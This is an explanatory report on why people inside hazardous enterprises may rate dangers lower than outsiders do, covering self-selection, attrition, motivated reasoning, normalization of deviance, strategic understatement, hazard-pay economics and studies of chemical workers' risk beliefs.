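# Why people inside risky enterprises may underestimate the danger: self-selection, motivated reasoning and normalization of deviance

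## Why insiders and outsiders can disagree about danger

People who build or run a hazardous technology often rate its dangers lower than outsiders do. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) reports that experts usually judge the risks of nuclear power, toxic waste, genetic engineering and food additives to be small or absent, while the public thinks they are high. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have offered several explanations for the gap. Some imply that the insiders are wrong, some imply that the outsiders are, and some leave open who is right.

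The people who know a technology best are also the people who chose to work on it, are paid for that work and have grown used to it. Regulators and others who have to decide how dangerous the technology is need these people's knowledge, but any of those three things may have biased their judgment. In this report, an insider is anyone who works in the enterprise whose risk is in question, from a welder to the chief executive, so insiders may also disagree with each other.

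Sjöberg noted exceptions to the pattern. Experts warn about smoking, drinking and radon gas in homes, and the public mostly ignores them. Sjöberg called experts who warn "protectors" and those who worry about the downsides of too much caution "promoters", and thought that what experts say fits the role they have accepted.

### Who joins and who leaves

Self-selection means that people choose whether to join or stay in a group because of a trait or belief, so its members differ from the people who could have joined. This can happen at entry, as when people who think motorcycles are extremely dangerous do not buy them. A survey of owners will then find low estimates of the danger, even among those who have not yet ridden.

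People may join a risky enterprise because they think the danger is small (selection on belief) or because they mind a given danger less, whatever size they think it is (selection on risk tolerance). A rider who believes the accident statistics and buys a motorcycle anyway is an example of the second. The difference matters because selection on risk tolerance doesn't by itself change a group's estimates of the danger.

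Sjöberg reported signs among Swedish students aged 18 and 19 that beliefs about risk affect who enters a field. Students in science and technology programs, some of them future experts, worried much less about nuclear technology than other students did, although they had no expert knowledge yet. The gap between programs was larger than the gap between men and women, which studies of radiation risk regularly find. Teachers and classmates may already have influenced the students, so the study doesn't quite measure what they believed before choosing a program, but it does measure their beliefs long before they could earn a salary in the field.

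Selection can produce error even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a chemist has offers from three plants and judges the safety of each with some error, as often too high as too low. The chemist takes the plant that looks safest, and a plant is more likely to look safest if the chemist has underestimated its dangers. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived the general result that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to choose actions whose chance of success they overestimate. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware of this effect, and so expected too much of whatever they chose. They overestimated more when the options were closer in value, more uncertain, or more numerous. On this theory, people overestimate an option before they choose it, so the error cannot come from a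 wish to justify the choice afterwards.

Employers sort people too. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) uses a model of the firm to show how shared beliefs can arise, often unintentionally, as firms screen applicants, people choose where to work, and employees learn under a manager's direction. The motive can be innocent. People like to work with those who share their assumptions because such colleagues "will do the right thing", as Van den Steen put it in the working-paper version. In the model, the shared culture is stronger among more important employees and in older, more successful firms, and it survives turnover. If the same is true of beliefs about danger, senior people at established companies will be the most alike in their views, and they are usually the people outsiders hear from.

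Attrition, the departure of members, changes a group's average opinion if worried members leave more often than the others. Suppose a swimming club moves its sessions to a river, and the members who fear the current stop coming. Everyone who remains calls the river safe, though none of them has changed their mind. A visitor who treats these swimmers as typical of everyone who ever belonged to the club shows survivorship bias.

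The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle in which organizations attract and select people like their members, and lose those who don't fit (Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). The evidence for this cycle is mixed, and it concerns personality, not beliefs about danger. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, examined about 13,000 managers in 142 organizations and found that managers within an organization were relatively alike. The cycle predicts this similarity, but the finding doesn't show which step produced it. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step alone, using people who held offers from the same two organizations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement, which is weak support according to its abstract.

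### What changes after joining

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. For example, a couple who have just paid the deposit on a house beside a stream might read the surveyor's paragraph on flooding twice and remember only the word "unlikely".

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how people's wishes influence their conclusions, and much later work starts from this account. Someone who wants a certain conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that would support it, and uses them to build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. If they cannot build a plausible case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

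One source of such wishes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's conduct. A person can relieve it by changing the belief. Kunda reports that by the 1980s researchers had come to think dissonance arises only when someone freely chooses an act with foreseeable bad consequences, because that choice threatens the person's view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Freely deciding to work on something that might kill people would seem to qualify. But Kunda saw no reason to treat dissonance as the only source. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list money and enjoyment of what one is doing among other proposed motives, but note an argument that these have an effect only when they involve a person's identity.

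The measured effects are mostly shifts of degree. In a 1959 experiment that Kunda cites, experimenters induced people to describe a boring task as "very enjoyable". These people later rated it 1.35 on a scale with a maximum of 5, compared with a starting attitude of about −0.45. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a control group, but still opposed it. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the bias is strongest where information is ambiguous, and that everyday experience corrects beliefs that conflict with it. For example, people can't go on thinking they are great athletes if they do badly in every race. People get few such corrections about a catastrophe that has never happened, so this check on the bias may be weaker where the stakes are highest.

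Expertise does not reliably protect people from biased reasoning. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions but more prone to them on politically charged ones. Hutmacher and colleagues found mixed results in the literature, with some studies linking scientific reasoning ability to less bias.

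Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its expectations as acceptable. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and is best known from her work on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose the cooks in a restaurant prop the fire door open one hot evening, and nothing happens. By September the door is always open, and when a new colleague shuts it, the cooks say to leave it alone. They don't need a motive to believe that the kitchen is safe, because each evening without a fire looks like evidence that it is, and they gradually relax their standard for what is acceptable.

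### Insiders may know more, or may say less than they believe

The insiders' low estimate of the danger may also be correct. An electrician who grabs a wire that the householder is afraid to touch probably knows that the circuit is dead. Laypeople also make errors that specialists do not. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and found that the public tended to believe that even a small exposure to a toxic or cancer-causing chemical would almost certainly cause harm. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer.

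Knowledge does not seem to explain the whole gap, though. Sjöberg reports that members of the general public who know more about a risk judge it smaller, but the correlation is only about 0.2, so knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation. When people rate their own knowledge, the correlation vanishes. As Sjöberg acknowledged, a correlation within the public cannot show what years of professional training do. Comparisons among professionals are more informative. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. *Evaluating chemical risks*, a British survey with 312 completed questionnaires, found the same split between industry and academia. Because these people share a discipline, it is hard to attribute the difference to one side's ignorance.

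One result of the American survey could reflect either motivated reasoning or prior belief. The industrial toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues in animal tests in general, but when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to have less confidence that it applied to humans. They may have doubted the result because it was unwelcome, but a person who joined industry because they already thought chemicals harmless would doubt it too. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this as a persistent problem in the field, because people usually already believe what they want to be true, so the same data fit both explanations. They cite a 2024 experiment that measured beliefs and wishes separately and found that both contributed to biased judgments.

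Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* describes a survey in which most Swedish nuclear waste experts, but very few members of the public, were satisfied with the current approach to the waste problem. Yet the experts rated non-nuclear risks the same as the public did, including radon in homes, which is also a radiation hazard. Neither a generally calm temperament nor a general understanding of radiation can explain that pattern. Perhaps people who were already less worried about nuclear waste in particular were more likely to enter the field. Motivated reasoning or detailed knowledge of how the waste is stored could also explain it.

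Confidence can also differ among insiders. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argued that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it, because the people who produce the knowledge behind it see its weak points and may be less certain than people who are committed to it from one step further away. But Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modelers, found that the builders of a model were sometimes less able than some of its users to identify its shortcomings.

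Strategic understatement means describing a risk as lower than one believes it to be. A landlord who knows that the boiler is failing, for example, might tell a new tenant that it has years left. The landlord has judged the risk correctly but is lying about it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) documented a similar gap at a company. It examined 16 temperature projections that scientists at Exxon and later ExxonMobil reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63 to 83% of them were accurate compared with later observations. The average projected warming, 0.20°C per decade, matched that of independent academic and government projections within the margin of uncertainty. Yet the company publicly overemphasized uncertainty and denigrated climate models. Someone who took its public statements as the beliefs of Exxon's scientists would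 have wrongly concluded that the scientists underestimated the warming. However, the people who ran the models may not have been the people who wrote the statements, so the gap does not by itself show that any individual understated a risk they believed in.

### A constructed workforce

An invented example shows how much selection and attrition can separate insiders' views of danger from outsiders', without any error or dishonesty. Imagine 1,000 people qualified to work at some enterprise, whose median estimate of the probability that it causes a catastrophe is 1%. Their estimates follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two thirds fall between 0.1% and 10%. That spread is wide but not absurd, since Sjöberg cites a study in which teams of experts estimating a failure probability at a nuclear plant initially differed by a factor of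 up to 50.

If only those who put the risk below 1% join, the 500 joiners are the lower half of the curve, and their median is the 25th percentile of the whole pool. That is 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, which corresponds to an estimate of about 0.21% (1% divided by 10 to the power 0.674). If the most worried quarter of the joiners then leave (125 people, who all put the risk above about 0.48%), the remaining 375 are the lowest 37.5% of the original pool. Their median is the 18.75th percentile, 0.887 standard deviations below the middle, or about 0.13%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the workforce's typical estimate is now nearly eight times lower than that of the qualified population.

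Suppose instead that the 500 people with the highest risk tolerance join, and that risk tolerance is unrelated to how dangerous people think the enterprise is. The joiners' estimates are then effectively a random sample, so the median stays at 1%. Real decisions probably mix selection on estimates with selection on tolerance, because a person compares an estimate of the danger with a personal limit. Suppose people join when their estimate falls below their limit. If the limits are independent of the estimates and have the same median and spread, the joiners' median estimate is about 0.29%.

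| Who works there | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone qualified | 1% |
| Everyone qualified, after the most worried quarter leave | 0.48% |
| Only those who put the risk below 1% | 0.21% |
| Only those who put it below 1%, after the most worried quarter of them leave | 0.13% |
| The half who mind danger least, whatever their estimate | 1% |
| Those whose estimate falls below their own limit | 0.29% |

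Selection has a larger effect when qualified people disagree more to begin with, and little effect when they already agree. If their estimates were spread half as widely, the median estimate among those who join because they put the risk below 1% would be 0.46% instead of 0.21%. This arithmetic doesn't show whether insiders or outsiders are right. If the true probability is 0.1%, selection and attrition have moved the workforce's view closer to the truth. Inferring the wider pool's view from the insiders' view requires some idea of how much estimates vary in that pool and how selection and attrition determined who is now inside.

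### What each explanation predicts

The explanations all predict that insiders worry less than outsiders, but they differ in their other predictions. Researchers could check these differences by comparing new recruits with veterans, people who leave with people who stay, and public statements with private conduct, meaning what insiders do with their own money or safety. A belief inferred from such conduct is called a revealed belief. Each row below assumes that only one explanation applies.

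| Explanation | New recruits and veterans | Leavers and stayers | Private conduct and public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on belief | Recruits are below qualified outsiders on the first day; veterans are no lower | Same estimates | They match: insiders stake their own money and safety on the low figure |
| Selection on risk tolerance | Both give the same estimates as outsiders | Same estimates, though leavers may mind the danger more | They match: insiders admit the danger and accept it |
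| Attrition of the worried | Recruits resemble outsiders; veterans are lower as a group, though no one's estimate moved | Leavers were more worried before they left | They match |
| Motivated reasoning | Each person's estimate falls after committing to the work | Leavers' estimates rise once they have no stake | They match |
| Normalization of deviance | Estimates fall as warning signs pass without disaster; recruits find the veterans' standards surprising | Little difference at departure | They match |
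| Better knowledge | Estimates fall with training; equally informed outsiders agree | Leavers keep their low estimates | They match |
| Strategic understatement | Private estimates show no pattern by length of service | Leavers' statements become grimmer once they can speak freely | They diverge: reassurance in public, caution in private |

Recruits are a useful baseline because the job has had little time to change their views. *Early labor market experience and preferences for social spending*, which studies a different question, focuses on new entrants for this reason. If people choose occupations that fit views they already hold, a survey of established workers will make those views look like effects of the job. Recruits are still an imperfect baseline, because they have already accepted the job and may have begun wanting to think well of it when they did. The best time to measure people's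 views is therefore before they choose the job.

A former employee who calls the enterprise dangerous fits several rows of the table. If the explanation is attrition, that person already saw the danger while employed and the remaining colleagues did not. If it is motivated reasoning, the person recognized the danger only after the pay stopped. If it is strategic understatement, the colleagues who stayed also believe the enterprise is dangerous but are not saying so. An interview after the departure cannot distinguish these explanations, but it might be possible to do so with a private record dated before the departure and an anonymous survey of those who stayed.

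How insiders act in their private lives is the best test of whether they think the danger is greater than they say, since under all the other explanations they are sincere. It is much less useful for telling those other explanations apart. An engineer who buys a house next to the plant may know the plant is safe, may have talked themselves into thinking so, or may mind the danger less than the neighbors do.

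## Who takes dangerous jobs

Economists have mostly used wages to study how risk-tolerant people sort into dangerous jobs. The workers they study face the physical danger themselves, and many do manual jobs. Researchers usually infer how much these workers mind danger from the extra pay they accept for it or from their behavior outside work.

### Extra pay for extra danger

If two jobs need the same skill and one is more dangerous, workers will avoid the dangerous one until its employer raises the pay, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage. Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, estimated it at about $500 a year for the average American worker who faces an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying on the job. Each year, 10,000 such workers would together receive $5 million in extra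 pay, and on average one of them would die from the added risk. The $5 million is known as the value of a statistical life, although it is a price for many small risks and not for anyone's certain death.

*The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976) shows that when workers weigh extra pay against danger, those who need the least extra pay fill the most dangerous jobs. For example, one roofer might work on steep roofs for an extra $300 a year, while an equally skilled roofer would want $900. If steep roofs pay an extra $500, the first roofer takes them and the second stays on flat ones.

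Employers also differ in what it would cost them to reduce danger. Thaler and Rosen give the example of changing light bulbs on the television tower of a New York skyscraper, which is more dangerous than changing them in the offices below and would be expensive to make safe. A firm with such work may find it cheaper to pay higher wages than to remove the danger. Thaler and Rosen's data came from jobs perhaps five times as risky as most, so they warned that the extra pay in those jobs understates what an average worker would demand.

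In this theory, tolerance matters only because some harm is beyond the reach of insurance. Thaler and Rosen begin with a case in which an accident has probability *p*, costs the worker a fixed share *k* of the wage, and does no other harm. Workers can buy fairly priced insurance for the whole loss. All jobs are then equally attractive when the wage is

W(p) = C / (1 − pk),

where *C* is the wage in a perfectly safe job. If *C* is $50,000, an accident costs 20% of the wage and its probability is 5%, the dangerous job pays $50,505. Insurance costs the extra $505, and the worker has $50,000 left with or without an accident. A timid person and a bold one would be equally happy to take the job. Their attitudes start to matter when insurance is incomplete or expensive, or when accidents bring pain or death.

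People also differ in how well they cope with danger. A person with an excellent sense of balance is less likely to fall from a scaffold, and in Thaler and Rosen's model such people apply for the riskier jobs. If they call the scaffold safe, they may be right only about their own risk.

### Smokers, seat belts and single parents

To test whether risk tolerance sorts people into jobs, researchers need evidence of that tolerance from outside work. Hersch and Viscusi (1990) used smoking and seat belt use. According to Viscusi's later summary, the extra pay of nonsmokers who wore seat belts implied a value of $83,200 per job injury, compared with $26,100 for smokers who did not wear them. People who took only one of the two precautions fell in between. At these values, an additional 1 in 100 chance of injury each year raised annual pay by about $832 for the most cautious group and about $261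 for the least cautious.

Viscusi took this as evidence that workers choose jobs rationally according to their attitudes to risk. But a driver might not wear a seat belt because crashes seem unlikely, and a smoker might doubt that cigarettes are very harmful. Such people might accept little extra pay for a dangerous job because they underestimate the danger, and the wage figures alone can't distinguish this selection on belief from selection on attitudes to risk.

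In *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers* (2001), Viscusi and Hersch found that smokers took riskier jobs than nonsmokers but received less total pay for the risk. Greater tolerance for risk cannot explain this alone, because if both groups faced the same offers, the people who chose more danger would collect more total danger pay, even if they would have settled for less. Viscusi and Hersch concluded that smokers face worse offers, with a smaller raise for each increase in danger. They also found that smokers had more injuries than nonsmokers in jobs with the same measured risk. An employer who expects more accidents from a worker has a reason to offer that worker less, and Thaler and Rosen had already noted that careless workers might face a separate market. Part of the gap between $83,200 and $26,100 may therefore reflect what employers offered rather than what workers wanted.

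In a cleaner test, DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, used family structure as a sign of how willing people are to trade safety for wages. They modeled how people choose occupations based on injury risk and other features of the work. Among both men and women, single parents avoided the risk of death the most. They also estimated that differences in this risk explain about a quarter of the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations.

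Becoming a single parent gives a person more reason to fear dying but no new information about how many loggers die each year. Tolerance of risk therefore explains this result better than beliefs about the danger do, and the result doesn't depend on whether dangerous jobs pay well. If the model did not fully account for other features of dangerous jobs, such as long shifts or work far from home, single parents may be avoiding some of the jobs for those reasons instead.

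Evidence on engineers and scientists in hazardous fields is thin. Smoking, seat belt use and family structure are only proxies for attitudes to risk, and in all of these studies the danger falls on the worker. A reactor designer may face little personal danger while exposing thousands of others to it. Someone who would risk injury for higher pay might be unwilling to risk injuring a stranger, or the reverse. Sjöberg's science and technology students, who worried less about nuclear technology than their peers did, are closer to the engineers and scientists in question. But worry depends both on how large people think a danger is and on how much they mind it, so the students' lower worry may not mean that they thought the danger was smaller.

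### People who have little choice

In a discussion of Gelman (2026), *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, a reader quoted William Brewer's journal from California in the 1860s. Brewer described mercury works where men earned $20 a day to clean the chambers that collected the vapor. Many ruined their health in three or four days, yet there was "no want of hands". These men may have minded the danger less than other people, or they may have needed the money more.

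John Stuart Mill thought that people usually took dangerous jobs out of need. He accepted that danger might raise pay among similar workers in similar jobs, but wrote that the worst jobs generally paid the least because they fell to "those who have no choice". Robinson (1986), in *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs*, pointed out that Mill's theory is compatible with Smith's, which requires that workers know about the danger, dislike it and could take another job. Workers who have no other job to take will accept a dangerous one for little or no extra pay, however much they fear it.

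Robinson compared wages in several American surveys from the 1970s and early 1980s. Workers in hazardous occupations earned 3 to 10% less than workers in safe ones, even after adjustment for education, experience and other characteristics. Workers in hazardous industries, however, earned 5 to 11% more than workers in safe industries. But white-collar workers in hazardous industries, such as secretaries at mining companies, received at least as large a premium as blue-collar workers, even though they faced less of the danger. The premium disappeared when Robinson accounted for how unionized each industry was.

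Smith's theory fit the data for blue-collar workers somewhat better when Robinson used their own reports of serious hazards. Those in hazardous jobs earned slightly more than comparable workers in safe jobs, but the difference was statistically significant only for young men, who earned $6.79 an hour in hazardous jobs and $6.38 in safe ones. Robinson concluded that employers have a strong incentive to design hazardous jobs for people with few alternatives, since these people can demand the least extra pay.

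The economists Peter Dorman and Les Boden expanded this objection in *Risk without reward*, a 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. They argue that employers usually have more bargaining power than workers, that unemployment makes it hard to refuse a bad job, and that employers have a reason to hide hazards. They give the example of the 1.5 million nursing assistants in the United States, who are injured at more than twice the average rate and have median pay barely above the poverty level for a family of four.

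Dorman and Boden also note that estimated danger premiums tend to be smaller for groups with less power. In a 2003 study by Viscusi, the percentage increase in pay for a given risk of death was just under 60% as large for Black workers as for white workers. In a later study by Viscusi and a coauthor, Mexican immigrants in more dangerous work earned less than those in safer work. Dorman and Boden think unequal power explains this pattern better than a high tolerance for danger does. They reject the implication that Black workers and Mexican immigrants care less about staying alive. Their argument also weakens the case that smokers' low premiums show a high tolerance for danger.

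Explicit hazard pay follows a different pattern. In a survey during the Covid-19 pandemic, published by the Economic Policy Institute, 29.5% of people working outside the home had received some extra pay for increased risk, including one-time bonuses. The share was 40.6% among Black workers and 26.8% among white workers, and union members were hardly more likely to receive it than other workers. These shares don't show how much extra pay people received or how much danger they faced, so they can't show whether the pay was adequate.

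### Why economists disagree about the premium

Most estimates of danger premiums come from an equation of this form:

log of wage = a + b × (worker's characteristics) + c × (risk of death in the job)

*c* measures how much pay rises with danger among workers who are otherwise alike. Much of the dispute is about factors the equation leaves out.

Defenders of the theory say that the estimates of *c* are too low because surveys record a worker's schooling and experience but not everything that makes the worker valuable to an employer. The most capable workers can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, so comparing safe and dangerous jobs partly means comparing more and less capable people. According to Gelman (2023), in a post also titled *Risk without reward*, Dorman said that every economist who reviewed the report made this objection.

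Dorman replied that missing facts about employers cause the opposite error. An industry with expensive machinery or few competitors may pay well for reasons unrelated to danger. If it is also dangerous, researchers who leave out those reasons will attribute the high wages to the danger. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, tested this with American survey data from 1982. When they added information about industries, the measured premium changed so much that they doubted it existed. Their strongest finding was that nonunion workers probably faced relatively high risks for low wages.

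The measure of risk is another weakness. Dorman and Boden note that it covers fatal injuries, which killed a little over 5,000 American workers in 2018, but not fatal occupational diseases, which kill an estimated 26,000 to 72,000 a year. It is also an average for everyone in the same occupation and industry. In one of Viscusi's studies, each risk figure applied to about 250 workers on average. If the better-paid workers in a group also have the safer jobs, the equation will not account for this.

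Both omissions from the equation are plausible, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions. Gelman added that the raw relationship between risk and pay is strongly negative, because high-paying jobs are usually very safe. A pay premium for risk therefore appears only after researchers add other variables, and its size depends partly on which ones they choose.

When readers of Gelman's 2026 post cited newer studies that do find premiums, Dorman allowed that a premium was plausible in Alaskan fishing, where everyone knows the danger and capable workers are probably scarce. But he doubted that the fishing study had separated the danger of working in bad weather from its unpleasantness. Fishing crews who know the risk and can find other work meet Robinson's conditions for hazard pay, but an office cleaner exposed to an undisclosed chemical does not. Compensating wages therefore probably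 exist in some jobs and are small or absent in many others. Sorting by risk tolerance should also be strongest where people can turn down dangerous work.

### The same estimate, a different decision

People who take a dangerous job for lack of alternatives may think it just as dangerous as outsiders do, or more so, and stay anyway. An observer can therefore infer little about their beliefs or their tolerance for risk from the fact that they are there. Their view of the danger may also change once they start work. Dorman and Boden argue that workers often relieve cognitive dissonance by denying the danger, and quote a common refrain, "You have to get it out of your mind". In the discussion of Gelman's post, Dorman suggested that good pay might strengthen this denial by giving workers more reason to keep the job, but had never seen the idea properly tested.

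Sorting by risk tolerance can change people's decisions without changing their estimates of the danger. Two groups of engineers might read the same inspection report on a dam and both put the chance of failure over the next decade at 1 in 200. The more tolerant group leaves the dam as it is, and the more cautious group pays to reinforce it. Both would give a regulator the same probability, but if asked whether the dam is safe, the tolerant group would say yes and the cautious group no, because the answer depends on how much risk each group considers acceptable.

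A regulator could therefore accept the risk-tolerant engineers' estimate of 1 in 200 and still reject their decision. Raising the estimate would be a mistake, because these engineers have not underestimated the risk. The people living below the dam may want a lower limit on risk than the engineers who run it do.

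## What chemical workers believe about their own hazards

Dorman and Boden suggest that workers cope with danger by denying it. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a formal model of this idea in 1982. It explains how someone could knowingly take a dangerous job and later come to believe that the job is safe. Studies of chemical workers and others in hazardous jobs partly test the model. As in the wage studies, these workers face the hazard themselves.

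### Choosing to believe that a job is safe

As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarizes the argument, higher wages draw workers into hazardous jobs. Because of cognitive dissonance, the workers later convince themselves that the jobs are not hazardous, so they don't buy the available safety equipment.

Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, since fear is unpleasant. They also assumed that people have some control over their beliefs, for example by choosing whom to listen to, and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. The last assumption matters because workers in their model start a hazardous job before any safety equipment exists. They spend the first months either afraid or convinced that there is nothing to fear, and those who are convinced see no reason to buy the equipment when it goes on sale.

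A simplified version of the decision needs four quantities:

- *q*, the true probability of an accident after the equipment goes on sale
- *A*, the cost of an accident to the worker
- *s*, the price of the equipment, which prevents the accident
- *f*, the cost of living with the fear until the equipment arrives

A worker who admits the danger bears the fear and then buys the equipment, at a total cost of *f* + *s*. A worker who believes the job is safe pays for neither but still runs the real risk, which costs *qA* on average. The comfortable belief is therefore cheaper when

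qA < s + f

The equipment is worth its price whenever *qA* is greater than *s*. So the worker turns down equipment worth buying when

s < qA < s + f

Suppose a worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost $500,000, so the expected loss is $500. The equipment costs $400, and the fear that comes with admitting the danger is as bad as losing $250. Together these come to $650, which is more than the expected loss, so the worker prefers to believe that the job is safe and goes without equipment that would have saved $100 more than its price. If the fear were only as bad as losing $50, the total would be $450, and the worker would admit the danger and buy the equipment. The worker would also buy it if the accident were twice as likely, even if the fear also doubled, because the total would be $900 and the expected loss would be $1,000.

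Admitting only part of the danger might not change the decision. To justify spending $400, the worker has to believe the probability is at least 0.8 in 1,000. If fear rises in proportion to the believed danger, that belief brings fear equivalent to a $200 loss. The total is then $600, still more than $500.

In this model, people deceive themselves only when being wrong would hurt them less than living with the fear and buying the equipment. Someone whose mistake would mainly hurt other people loses little by holding a comfortable belief, so the model may fit managers and designers better than the workers it describes. It also gives a reason for safety laws even if workers know the danger when they are hired. If a law required the equipment in the example, the worker would pay $400, avoid the accident and never need to be afraid.

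In the model, workers know the true danger when they accept the job, so the employer still has to pay them extra for it. Compensating wages are therefore not evidence against the model. Workers should underestimate the risk only after they have settled into the job, so their beliefs at that point are a better test.

### Does acting against a belief change it?

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. A worker who thinks both "I handle this solvent every day" and "this solvent can damage my liver" could resolve the conflict by quitting, but doubting the warnings may be easier.

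Psychologists have often tested the theory by persuading people to act against their own opinions and then measuring whether those opinions change. In a common version, students write arguments for a university policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. According to the usual account, students who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further toward the position they defended.

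Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study of 30 students, which had reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. At nearly all the laboratories, students in two of the groups had up to five minutes to argue for higher tuition fees. A third group wrote about other topics that a university committee might examine.

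The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it did not change their attitudes to the policy. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong support, students who had been free to refuse averaged 2.60 and those who had been told to write averaged 2.66. The difference of −0.03 standard deviations is indistinguishable from zero. The third group averaged 2.14. Arguing for an unwelcome policy therefore seems to have raised support by about half a point, or 0.26 standard deviations, whether or not students felt free to refuse.

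Vaidis and colleagues found some signs of dissonance. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted than the third group, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. But among students who had been free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted tended to support the policy less, so there was no sign that discomfort had pushed them toward it. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that the students had persuaded themselves just by thinking of arguments.

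Critics objected that the students who had simply been told to write still felt fairly free, and may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that several earlier studies had reported the expected effect even though their comparison groups felt even freer, and that most earlier studies had very few people in each group. They agreed that the failed replication did not disprove dissonance theory, because they had tested only one method.

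The result weakens the view that dissonance requires a free choice, a view Kunda described as common by the 1980s. People who took a hazardous job because they had no alternative may come to see it as safer just as readily as people who chose it. But the students' attitudes changed only slightly, and they still opposed the policy afterwards. Akerlof and Dickens's argument requires a change large enough to make someone refuse worthwhile protection. Years of work could have a larger effect than five minutes of writing, but the experiment didn't test this.

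### A new label at the plant

Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, measured what chemical workers believed about their own jobs. They told the workers that a new chemical would replace the ones they currently handled, and showed each worker a warning label for one of four chemicals. The four were sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), a harmless comparison; chloroacetophenone, an industrial chemical that irritates the eyes and makes them water; asbestos, whose label warned of cancer; and TNT, whose label warned of high explosives.

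The workers estimated the danger of their jobs before and after seeing the label. They expressed it as an annual probability of injury, so 0.10 means that a worker considered the job as risky as a 1 in 10 chance of injury each year. They also said how much more pay they would want. Viscusi later reported these averages:

| New chemical | Workers | Risk before label | Risk after label | Extra annual pay demanded (1982 dollars) |
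|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium bicarbonate | 31 | 0.12 | 0.06 | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone | 106 | 0.10 | 0.18 | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 102 | 0.09 | 0.26 | $2,996 |
| TNT | 96 | 0.10 | 0.31 | $5,158 |

Of the workers who saw the TNT label, 73% said they would quit without extra pay for the added danger, though saying this is much easier than quitting. The extra pay workers demanded rose roughly in line with the danger they perceived. Dividing each demand by the increase in perceived risk gives about $24,000 per expected injury for chloroacetophenone, $18,000 for asbestos and $25,000 for TNT. According to Viscusi, these rates are comparable to what American workers receive for real job risks, which suggests that the workers took the question seriously.

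The estimates from before the label are the more useful test of Akerlof and Dickens because they concern jobs the workers already had. All four groups put the risk of their current jobs at between 0.09 and 0.12, above the chemical industry's accident rate of 0.06 that year. If the workers had talked themselves into feeling safe, their estimates should have been lower than the true risk, and by this measure they were not.

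When workers in the baking soda group learned that this harmless powder would replace their chemicals, their average risk estimate fell from 0.12 to 0.06, the same as the industry's accident rate. They apparently attributed about half the danger of their jobs to the chemicals and the rest to ordinary accidents such as falls. Workers who had been denying that their chemicals were dangerous would have had little reason to lower their estimates. The group had only 31 workers, so the exact match with the accident rate may be a coincidence.

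The accident rate is also an incomplete measure of the danger, because it poorly reflects diseases that appear decades after exposure, whereas the workers were asked for a single number covering all hazards. If the chemicals caused enough cancer, an estimate of 0.10 could still have been too low. The comparison is evidence against the idea that these workers denied danger in general, but they could still have underestimated particular diseases.

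*Effect of hazard warning on workers' attitudes and risk taking behavior* (Farid and Lirtzman, 1991) reports a similar experiment at chemical firms in Egypt. Workers in more hazardous jobs gave higher estimates of the danger, and labels that described a greater hazard led to higher estimates for the new product. Workers who saw more danger also demanded more extra pay and were more inclined to quit. The American pattern therefore also appeared outside the United States.

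Workers' views of danger also tend to follow real differences in injury rates between industries. Econlib's *Job Safety*, an encyclopedia entry by Viscusi, describes a study of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% called their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in industries with forty or more. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the chance of a disabling injury is at most 1% a year in the first group and at least 8% in the second.

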